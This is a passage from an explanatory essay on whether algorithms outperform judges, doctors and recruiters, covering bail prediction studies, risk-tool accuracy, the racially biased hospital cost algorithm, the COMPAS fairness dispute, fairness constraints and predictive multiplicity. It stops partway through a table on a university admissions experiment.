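In the simulation, the algorithm either reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that judges released 72% of defendants in its portion of these records, and that 15.1% of those released failed to appear. At these rates, judges jail 280 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 109 of the 720 released fail to appear. At the simulation's upper limits, the algorithm would either prevent about 27 of those 109 failures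 or free about 117 of the 280 people in jail. Choosing between these options, or a mixture of them, is a question of policy.

The figures are estimates of what would happen if the algorithm's decision were final in every case and defendants, police and prosecutors behaved as they did between 2008 and 2013. No court tested this. In practice judges can reject an algorithm's advice, so the gains from giving them a score could be much smaller.

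### How the judges misjudged risk

Some of the evidence against the judges comes from how the defendants they released actually behaved, not from a simulation. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, a revised 2023 lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein reports that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and police rearrested 62.7%. These people were far riskier than the typical released defendant. Even so, more than four in ten came to court, so a rule that jailed the whole group would still be wrong about many individuals.

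The judges also had inconsistent thresholds. The additional defendants jailed by strict judges came from all parts of the risk range. If the judges had agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they accepted, the strict judges would have jailed everyone the lenient judges jailed, plus the next riskiest defendants. According to Sunstein, if the strictest judges had picked by risk, they could have jailed the same number of people and increased the resulting reduction in crime by 75.8%, or kept the same reduction and jailed only 48.2% as many people.

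The judges tended to treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious. Sunstein calls this current offence bias. For example, a man with a long history of missed court dates might go free because his latest arrest was for shoplifting. The two kinds of mistake are in opposite directions, so they could cancel out in a court's average error.

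In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that in the same study, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without using data on what defendants later did. Decisions based on this model led to less crime than the judges' own. This repeats Goldberg's result in a real court with more complicated models. The judges saw and heard things in the courtroom that the model could not use, and on balance decisions were better without whatever the model left out.

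Part of what it left out may have been the defendant's appearance. Sunstein describes work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study. They found that a defendant's police photograph helps predict whether the judge will choose jail, even after allowing for race, skin colour and other demographic characteristics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed or had wider, puffier faces.

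### Aims that the algorithm ignores

Current offence bias has another possible explanation. A judge may know that a man accused of a violent assault is likely to come to court, yet jail him because the consequences of being wrong about him seem worse. The judge has then predicted correctly but is pursuing an aim that the algorithm doesn't measure. Researchers call this the omitted payoffs problem. It is serious in sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gave judges a narrower task, and they found that the gains remained after they allowed for judges possibly wanting to protect defendants' jobs or marriages.

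The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) compared the recommendations of New York's current risk assessment tool with judges' decisions from 2021 to 2023. The table shows the share of defendants the tool recommended releasing on a promise to return, with no bail or other conditions, and the share judges released that way.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted release |
|---|---|---|
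| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |

The tool recommended release about equally often for violent and nonviolent felonies, while the judges were much harsher when the charge was violent. This looks like current offence bias, but New York's bail law now also depends on the charge. A reform passed in 2019 ended bail and pretrial detention in more than nine out of ten misdemeanour and nonviolent felony cases (Center for Court Innovation, 2021). Judges can therefore set bail or order detention in many violent cases but not in most others, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the judges and the tool is a mistake.

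### A test that allows for other aims

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, developed a method to test whether any consistent set of aims, together with any private information about defendants, could explain a judge's decisions if the judge were predicting accurately. If nothing could, the judge must be making systematic mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig applied this method to the same New York records.

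Suppose a judge jails everyone whose chance of failing to appear is above a threshold, say 30%. Any group the judge releases should then have an average failure rate of 30% or less, and any group the judge jails should have an average rate of at least 30%. The same logic holds for any threshold, even if the judge knows things that the records leave out. If the defendants this judge releases from the riskiest tenth fail to appear 40% of the time, while those the judge jails from the safest tenth would have failed at most 20% of the time, no threshold can explain both rates. The 20% figure is an estimate based on how similar defendants behaved when lenient judges released them.

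The threshold may also differ between kinds of defendant. One version of the test allows for judges being more lenient towards the young, and another allows for them being stricter when the charge is a felony. Some limit is necessary, because if a judge's aims could vary with every recorded fact, any decision would count as rational. The result therefore depends on correctly assuming which facts affect a judge's aims. If judges were also reluctant to jail married people, and marriage was related to the risk of missing court, the test could count a preference as an error.

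Rambachan and Ludwig examined the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. After correcting for the chance that some judges would fail the test by bad luck, they found that 20% to 32% of the judges made systematic mistakes, depending on which aims the researchers allowed for. The often-quoted estimate of "at least 20%" is therefore a share of judges, though Courthouse News misread it as meaning that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges. It is a minimum because a judge who passes the test may still be making mistakes that some unusual set of aims could explain.

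The judges who failed the test didn't distinguish enough between the safest defendants and the riskiest. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth, and most involved Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the middle of the risk range, every judge passed.

That pattern affects the case for replacing judges. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated a statistical rule that took over all the decisions of the judges who had failed the test. Whether the rule improved on the judges depended on how much harm one attributes to jailing a person who would have come to court. The rule did better for most of the values they tried, but for values between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale it did no better or did worse. These comparisons use the most pessimistic estimate for both the rule and the judges, because nobody knows exactly what the jailed defendants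 would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a firmer result from Rambachan's 2024 article, that an algorithm that replaced judges only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes did better than the judges alone.

A likely reason is that the middle of the range includes defendants with ambiguous records, and a judge's extra information may help in those cases. A rule that decided every case would remove judges' mistakes but also lose that information. It would also be sensible to retest any such rule on recent cases, because the 2019 reform changed when New York judges can set bail.

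### A tool that did worse than judges

The algorithm in the bail study was a research model, but courts mostly use simpler tools. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that one of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than the judges it was meant to help. It uses points for age and criminal history to produce separate scores for the risk of failing to appear, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second fixed procedure turns these scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise.

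The data come from a randomised trial in which judges saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 36% of the defendants, while judges required it for 25%. The tool and the judge disagreed in 284 cases, and the tool's recommendation was harsher in 195 of them.

To compare the judge's accuracy with the tool's, we need only the cases in which they disagreed. In 195 of these the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is on record. If 39 of those defendants missed court (an invented figure), the judge was right about 156 people and the tool about 39. In the other 89 cases the judge required cash, and nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released on a promise alone. But even if the tool was right about all 89, it would have been right in only 128 cases, compared with the judge's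 156. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such limits from the trial and found that the tool alone misclassified significantly more people than the judges did, both for failure to appear and for new violent crime. In particular, it more often recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released.

This contradicts the New York study less directly than it might seem. A tool can rank defendants well and still be too harsh because somebody has set its threshold too low. In Dane County, the way scores were turned into recommendations was meant to reflect local resources and tolerance for risk. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this factor by comparing the algorithm and the judges at the same rate of jailing. Counting misclassified people also favours leniency when the outcome is rare. If only one in ten people in a group would commit a violent crime, demanding bail from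 all of them produces nine errors for every correct answer, but a county that greatly fears violence might accept that.

The study shows that using a fixed formula is not enough to outperform a judge. A large language model also did worse than the judges, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer models.

### How accurate the tools in use are

The simplest measure of a tool is the share of its predictions that are right, but this can be misleading. In the New York records, about 15% of released defendants failed to appear, so a tool that predicted that everybody would appear would be right about 85% of the time but useless. The share also depends on the threshold between low and high risk.

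Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose that two defendants who reoffended had scores of 8 and 4, and three who did not had scores of 6, 3 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 and 6, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

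Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the results of several reviews:

| Review | Tools covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Desmarais and colleagues (2021) | Six tools for decisions before trial | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Fazel and colleagues (2022) | Nine tools for sentencing, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Fazel and colleagues (2022) | The same, samples over 500 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Fazel and colleagues (2012) | Nine tools in 13 countries, any offence | 0.66 (average) |
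| Fazel and colleagues (2012) | The same, violent offences | 0.72 (average) |

An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool ranks three in ten pairs in the wrong order. The wide range of results in the sentencing review narrows when the review excludes small studies, as expected if chance produced the extreme results. But even in the larger studies, the weakest result is not far above random scoring.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool doubled every defendant's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a judge who took the estimates literally would jail far more people. Researchers can detect this error by checking calibration, for example whether about 10% of the people with a 10% risk estimate do offend, but few studies report it. Many studies also count rearrests or new convictions as the outcome, and these depend on where the police patrol as well as on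 what people do. Failure to appear in court is more reliable in this respect because nobody has to detect a crime to record it.

The tools behind these figures are mostly points systems or simple weighted sums. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one case of more advanced machine learning being used in practice to predict crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They say the evidence is mixed on whether such methods predict crime better than older ones. This may be because the data usually consist of a few facts, such as age and past offences, which a simple sum can use almost as well. Rambachan and Ludwig's model, which combined two machine-learning methods, had an AUC of 0.69, within the range of the older tools. An algorithm can therefore improve on some judges' decisions without being very accurate, because those judges also rank defendants poorly.

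### Lay people against the tools

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online, with little or no experience of criminal justice, read a short description of each defendant and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool, also known for a dispute about racial fairness. *Psychological AI* notes that it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables. If untrained people could match the tool, it was hard to see why courts should buy it.

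Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. They then tried three other datasets, and algorithms beat the participants in all of them. In the original experiment, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. The algorithms' lead was particularly large when participants did not get this feedback. The algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors.

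Judges work under conditions closer to these. They wait months to learn an outcome, if they learn it at all, and they never find out what the people they jailed would have done. They also read police reports and victims' statements and listen to lawyers, whereas participants in these experiments saw only a few tidy, relevant facts. But the participants weren't judges and had no training. The experiments are better evidence of what helps people predict than of whether a particular court needs a tool.

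### Doctors and recruiters

Doctors make similar errors. Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from the medical record and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. The doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. They also failed to test many high-risk patients, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

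The doctors made both errors at once, which suggests that they were ranking patients badly, much as the strict New York judges ranked defendants badly. They gave too much weight to symptoms that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Caution or a wish to save money can't easily explain both errors, because a hospital that wanted to avoid missing heart attacks would test too many people at every level of risk, and one that wanted to cut costs would test too few.

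Suppose that tests find a blocked artery in 2% of patients ranked as low-risk and 20% of those ranked as high-risk. If a hospital moved 20 tests from the first group to the second, it could expect to find about four blockages instead of fewer than one, at the same cost. This assumes that untested high-risk patients resemble the tested ones, but a doctor may have had a good reason not to test, such as the patient being too frail for treatment. Selective labels are still a smaller problem here than in court, because an untested patient who has a heart attack often returns to hospital, while a jailed defendant cannot show whether they would have missed a hearing.

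Recruiters have the same difficulty as judges, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, compared managers at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The managers saw the test's recommendations but could overrule them. Given similar applicants, managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have stayed longer if they were overruling the test because they knew something useful about the applicants. This fits Yu and Kuncel's view that experts make too many exceptions to a formula. However, managers may also have wanted qualities that length of service doesn't measure, so omitted payoffs are a problem in hiring as well.

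An employer that trains an algorithm on its own past decisions has performance data only on the people it hired, so noise in those decisions can help. If recruiters are biased against applicants from a certain college but inconsistent about it, they will hire a few of them anyway, and an algorithm can learn from the results that these people do well. If the recruiters had applied their bias consistently, the data would contain no such people. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* develops a mathematical model in which enough noise in the human decisions can let an algorithm overcome the recruiters' bias. The conditions for removing the bias completely are extreme, so a partial reduction is more realistic. Once the algorithm makes the decisions, it rejects the same kinds of applicant every time, and the employer can discover that it is wrong about them only by hiring some of them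 anyway.

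## Bias that a consistent algorithm inherits

An algorithm trained on a prejudiced employer's records can keep rejecting the same kinds of applicant, although it has no prejudice of its own and its decisions don't vary from day to day. This is one of three faults that people call bias, and an algorithm can correct one of them while making another worse.

A cognitive bias is a habit of mind that makes a person err in a predictable way, such as the New York judges' habit of giving too much weight to the current charge. It differs from average error, which is the bias in the error equation, and from group bias, which covers both unequal errors and unequal treatment. Suppose a tool overestimates risk by 10 percentage points for people from the north of a city and underestimates it by 10 points for people from the south, and the two groups are the same size. The tool has no cognitive bias and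 its average error is zero, but because of its group bias, some northerners will stay in jail who should have been released.

Removing a cognitive bias can even widen the gap between groups. Two men charged with shoplifting may have stolen equally often in the past, but one has four earlier arrests and the other has one because the police patrol the first man's neighbourhood more heavily. A judge biased towards the current charge treats them much alike. A formula fitted to past rearrests gives more weight to the earlier arrests and scores the first man as far riskier. The formula may well predict rearrest better than the judge, because the police are more likely to arrest the first man again. But only the second man is now released, even though both behaved in the same way.

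### Arrests as a measure of crime

Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers of risk assessment tools usually have them predict arrests or convictions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that this choice is the main source of racial bias in tools such as COMPAS. Judges mostly want to know whether a defendant will commit a violent crime. But arrests for violence are rare and a model needs many examples, so developers tend to include arrests for minor offences too.

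Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a new offence. The police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter of those in the other, so the records contain 200 rearrests in the first group and 100 in the second. A formula that predicts rearrest well will give the first group twice the average risk of the second. Its developers could test it on the next year's records and find nothing wrong, because the same policing would have produced them.

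The evidence that this happens is strong for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Their case is weaker for violent crime. They cite research that found no higher rate of violence among Black people after controlling for factors such as neighbourhood and economic conditions. Such research helps explain why people offend, but overall rates of violence could still differ between groups because their economic conditions differ, and a risk tool's predictions reflect the overall rates.

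A model can also exaggerate differences in its data. If neighbourhood is the only useful fact, and the police rearrest 55% of people from one neighbourhood and 45% from another, the yes-or-no rule with the fewest mistakes will label everyone from the first neighbourhood high-risk and nobody from the second. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found a milder effect. COMPAS scores put Black defendants in the high-risk category 2.07 times as often as other defendants. When the researchers trained a logistic regression, a common statistical model, on these data, the ratio rose to 2.66.

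### Health costs as a measure of need

The clearest case of a badly chosen outcome comes from medicine. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, using 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as data on what later happened to the patients.

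The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia were also worse. The gap arose because the score was based on cost, which accurately recorded how much care patients had received but was a poor measure of how much they needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year on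 average. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or time off work, trusted doctors less, or received less attention from them.

Ordinary checks would have missed the problem. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, which in the top 5% of scores averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Black patients would also have seemed well represented, since they made up 17.7% of those the hospital selected automatically and only about 12% of the sample. Their share should have been even higher, because they were sicker.

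To estimate how many more Black patients would be selected without this bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill, and the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, which ignores their severity, although blood tests and other measurements point the same way.

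The researchers then trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm ranked in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
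| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three algorithms performed reasonably well by the usual standards, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also involved a trade-off, because the algorithm that was best at finding sick patients was worst at finding expensive ones. The manufacturer's choice made some sense, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on some other kinds of care, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget might have preferred to predict avoidable cost.

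When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs still excluded race and the statistical method stayed the same, so most of this group bias came from the choice of what to predict. The analysis used past data and didn't measure how much the change would have improved anyone's health.

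Doctors could correct the original scores before enrolling patients, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Missing people and stand-ins for race or sex

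Even when the outcome is well chosen, a formula can be inaccurate for a group that is underrepresented in the data. Suppose that 30% of men with a particular criminal record reoffend, but only 15% of women with the same record do. A developer has data on 900 such men and 100 such women and leaves sex out of the formula. There are 270 reoffenders among the men and 15 among the women, so the formula gives everyone a risk of 28.5%. That is nearly right for the men but almost twice as high as it should be for the women. Collecting data on more women would lower the shared estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong for both sexes unless the formula included sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that real risk assessment tools can overestimate women's risk in this way.

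Leaving out race can also fail because other facts are correlated with it. A postcode may indicate a person's race fairly well in a segregated city. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age also indicates race to some extent in American criminal records, because Black defendants tend to be younger than White ones. A formula that doesn't use race can therefore still produce different results by race. Deleting every fact correlated with race would remove much of the useful information, since age is also one of the better predictors of reoffending.

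Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the legal difficulty this creates. The law forbids treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, which may seem to require hiding the trait from the algorithm. The law also restricts neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group, but a developer who cannot use the trait has trouble finding or correcting that disadvantage.

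Bail data are also unrepresentative because they contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) developed a method for this situation in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They define bias as a difference in inputs, such as the number of past arrests, between White and Black defendants who are equally likely to miss court or commit a crime if released. Their method estimates these differences and removes them from the inputs, so it needs information about race to make the results less dependent on race.

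### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. It argued that a given score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. By that standard COMPAS did well, because Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates.

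Both sides were right about the numbers. ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning the share of those who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged as high-risk. Northpointe compared how often the tool's predictions came true. When the base rate (the share of people who reoffend) differs between groups, a tool whose predictions come true equally often for each group will usually have different false positive rates.

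Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and in group B, 200 do. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
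| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

A judge who sees a flag can give it the same weight in either group. But a person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to have a flag as a similar person in group B.

The general relation follows from counting the people in each row. If r is the share of a group who reoffend, p is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then:

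false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p × c

In this example, p and c are 0.6 in both groups, so the last two parts multiply to 0.4. The first part is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, which gives false positive rates of 40% and 10%. If p and c are equal across groups but r differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool flags nobody or every flag is correct.

A court could equalise the false positive rates, but another measure would then become unequal. If the court lowered group A's rate to 10% and kept 60% of the flags there correct, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group, of whom 75 would reoffend. It would then catch 15% of reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B. If the court instead raised group B's rate to 40% and the tool still caught 60% of reoffenders there, it would wrongly flag 320 people in group B, and only 27% of its flags there would be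 correct. Another possible standard is to flag the same share of each group. The original tool fails this too, because it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B.

The arithmetic does not determine which of these standards a court should adopt, or show that COMPAS is unbiased. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that its scores predicted rearrest equally well for both races, but the hospital algorithm also predicted cost about equally well for both races while underestimating how sick Black patients were. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a White one, Black and White defendants with the same score could be equally likely to be rearrested but not equally likely to commit another crime. Better records might narrow the difference in base rates, but the standards would still conflict if any real difference remained.

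### Whether a well-built algorithm can reduce discrimination

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, accepts that discrimination can enter an algorithm through its inputs or through the outcome it predicts, but he still thinks properly constructed algorithms are very promising for government agencies that want to end discrimination. An algorithm has no noise, and it doesn't use the mental shortcuts that produce cognitive biases. Selmi (2022) goes further and argues that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than human decision-makers do. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that their bail algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, add that disparities are easier to measure in an algorithm than in a person's judgement.

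The hospital study supports Sunstein's claim that a better design can remove much of the harm. Retraining thousands of doctors to spend equally on equally sick patients would be hard, whereas changing the algorithm's target required one company to revise one product. But the company had used the cost target for years without noticing the effect, and outside researchers found it only because they had unusually good access. Sunstein establishes that an algorithm can be less discriminatory than the people it replaces, but whether a particular one is depends on how it is built, and building one properly is difficult.

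Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the hospital algorithm's predicted costs with diagnoses and blood tests, which gave them a separate measure of need. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest, so a developer who suspects that arrest data are biased cannot simply switch to a better target.

### What fairness constraints cost

One alternative is to keep the flawed target and add a fairness constraint, which limits how far the predictions may differ between groups. Critics often object that any such limit makes the predictions less accurate, so courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these critics measure accuracy against rearrests. If rearrests are biased, a model that predicts them less well may predict crime just as well or better. They also cite research on models that developers could adopt to reduce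 discrimination without losing accuracy.

Their logic is sound. In the earlier example, where two groups offended equally but the police caught offenders at different rates, giving both groups the same average risk would correct an error. But the argument depends on the size of the correction, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could overcorrect. If the groups' real rates of offending differed somewhat, forcing equality would go too far, and nobody has a record of true offending that would show how much the rates differ.

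To measure racial bias in COMPAS scores, researchers estimated the effect of race and reported that Black defendants score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar defendants. They state that the comparison allows for criminal history. However, the variables they list include age, marital status and legal status, but no count of past arrests or convictions. Some of the difference could therefore reflect defendants' records, which may themselves reflect biased policing.

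Their experiments with constrained models are also less reassuring than the article's title suggests. One model had to label nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants low-risk, and it did so by labelling almost everyone low-risk. It labelled only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others high-risk, and missed 421 of the 441 people who were later rearrested. A tool that flags hardly anyone can satisfy several fairness standards at once, but it gives a judge little useful information.

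A second model used a constraint called equalised odds, which aims for equal false positive rates and equal rates of catching reoffenders. Adding up the results for both groups gives these totals:

| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 952 | 944 |
| High-risk label, but no rearrest | 141 | 39 |
| Low-risk label, but rearrested | 151 | 261 |

The model gave 102 fewer people a mistaken high-risk label but failed to flag 110 more people who were rearrested. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, which seems to support the claim that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, but a court may not regard the two kinds of error as equally bad. Among people with no rearrest, the share labelled high-risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others. The gap shrank in percentage points, but Black defendants were still nearly three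 times as likely to receive a mistaken high-risk label.

The constrained model also produced about half as many high-risk labels as the ordinary one (219 compared with 431), so much of the improvement for Black defendants may have come from greater leniency towards everybody. A fairer test would hold the number of high-risk labels constant, as Kleinberg and colleagues did when they compared their algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. The article makes a good case that lower accuracy in predicting rearrest does not prove a loss of public safety, but it does not show that the constraints it tested have no drawbacks.

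The same uncertainty affects lending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications, in which a constraint raised the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494. The model's accuracy for Black applicants, measured as agreement with lenders' past decisions, fell by almost 15 percentage points. The fall could mean that the model was approving people who would not repay, or that it had stopped copying unjustified refusals. A lender would have to make some of the extra loans and see how many borrowers repaid to find out which.

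## Arbitrary results that algorithms still produce

A formula that has learned from biased records repeats the same mistakes, but its consistency should at least rule out noise. Sunstein writes in his 2022 article on government agencies, "Algorithms eliminate noise," and adds in his Oxford lecture, *Algorithms Eliminate Noise*, that they do so by definition. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he says only that they will reduce it. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) likewise say only that algorithms are "much less prone" to noise than people.

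A fixed model produces no noise when it receives identical inputs. But people enter the facts, and developers replace models from time to time. Somebody also chose the model, often from many equally accurate ones.

In *Noise*, a talk at Oxford, Prunkl and Phillips-Brown (2023) argue that a system can compute the same function every time and still produce unwanted variation. Suppose a rule releases defendants aged 25 or over and jails younger ones. Two men with the same record were born two days apart, and only one has turned 25 by the day of their hearings. The rule is consistent, but the men get different results for no good reason, which is noise by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's own definition.

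### Data entry, training data and updates

Sunstein concedes that noise "doesn't quite vanish" with the Apgar score. Staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, and a total of 7 or more is usually reassuring. If two midwives disagree by one point about a baby's breathing, one may record a total of 7 and the other 6. Staff still have to judge how well the baby is breathing, even though the formula fixes how much breathing counts. Similarly, the formulas that outperformed the assessors in Yu and Kuncel's study used the assessors' own ratings, so a candidate might have received a different score after meeting a different psychologist.

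Noise can also enter through the training data. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, criticises Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for treating machine learning like ordinary programming, in which a person writes the rules. A model trained on people's past decisions may learn some of the noise in them as though it were a pattern.

One could call such a model noisy or say that it has turned noise into bias. In the earlier sentencing example, a model trained only on the harsher judge's decisions would give both offenders six years. It would have no noise, but its sentences would be two years too long on average, and its mean squared error would be 5, compared with 3 for the two judges together. A model that predicts an outcome, such as a missed court date, does not copy judges' decisions in this way.

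Training often involves chance too. A computer may start from random weights or process the cases in a random order, so training twice on the same data can produce two different models. When an organisation retrains its model on newer data, an application may also get a different score in May than it would have in April. The change may be an improvement, but to the applicant it looks much like occasion noise.

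### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. Suppose that two models each make the right prediction for 900 of 1,000 loan applicants. If no applicant is misjudged by both, the models disagree about 200 people. The bank's error rate is 10% whichever model it uses, but its choice determines which applicants are misjudged.

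Dawes found that the exact weights in a formula hardly affect its accuracy, but they can matter a great deal to an individual. The two formulas in the earlier example, which gave facts X and Y different weights, had results with a correlation of 0.80. Suppose that the results follow a bell curve and an employer accepts the top half. The share of applicants whom the two formulas put on opposite sides of the line is then:

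share with opposite results = arccos(r) ÷ π

Here r is the correlation between the formulas and the angle is in radians. At a correlation of 0.80, about 20% of applicants would get the opposite answer from the other formula, and even at 0.93, 12% would.

### The admissions experiment

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such disagreement affects real decisions. They worked with the admissions office of a highly selective American university, which had introduced an algorithm to help staff cope with more applications and fewer test scores.

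The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used gradient-boosted decision trees, the same general method as the New York bail study, and drew on school records, essays, activities and personal details. The researchers trained Model 1 on applicants from 2020–21 and Model 2 on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. Nothing else differed, so the two also resemble one model before and after retraining. On early applicants in the next admissions cycle, Model 1 had an AUC of 0.81 and Model 2 had one of 0.82.

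Admissions officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The average gap was about one and a half points, and for one applicant in five it was at least three. The scores differed most often in the middle of the range.

For each applicant, a computer randomly chose which model's score to show officers, who didn't know which model had produced it. Both scores were defensible, though one was more favourable, so the design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a misleading score. The table covers the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed.

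| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
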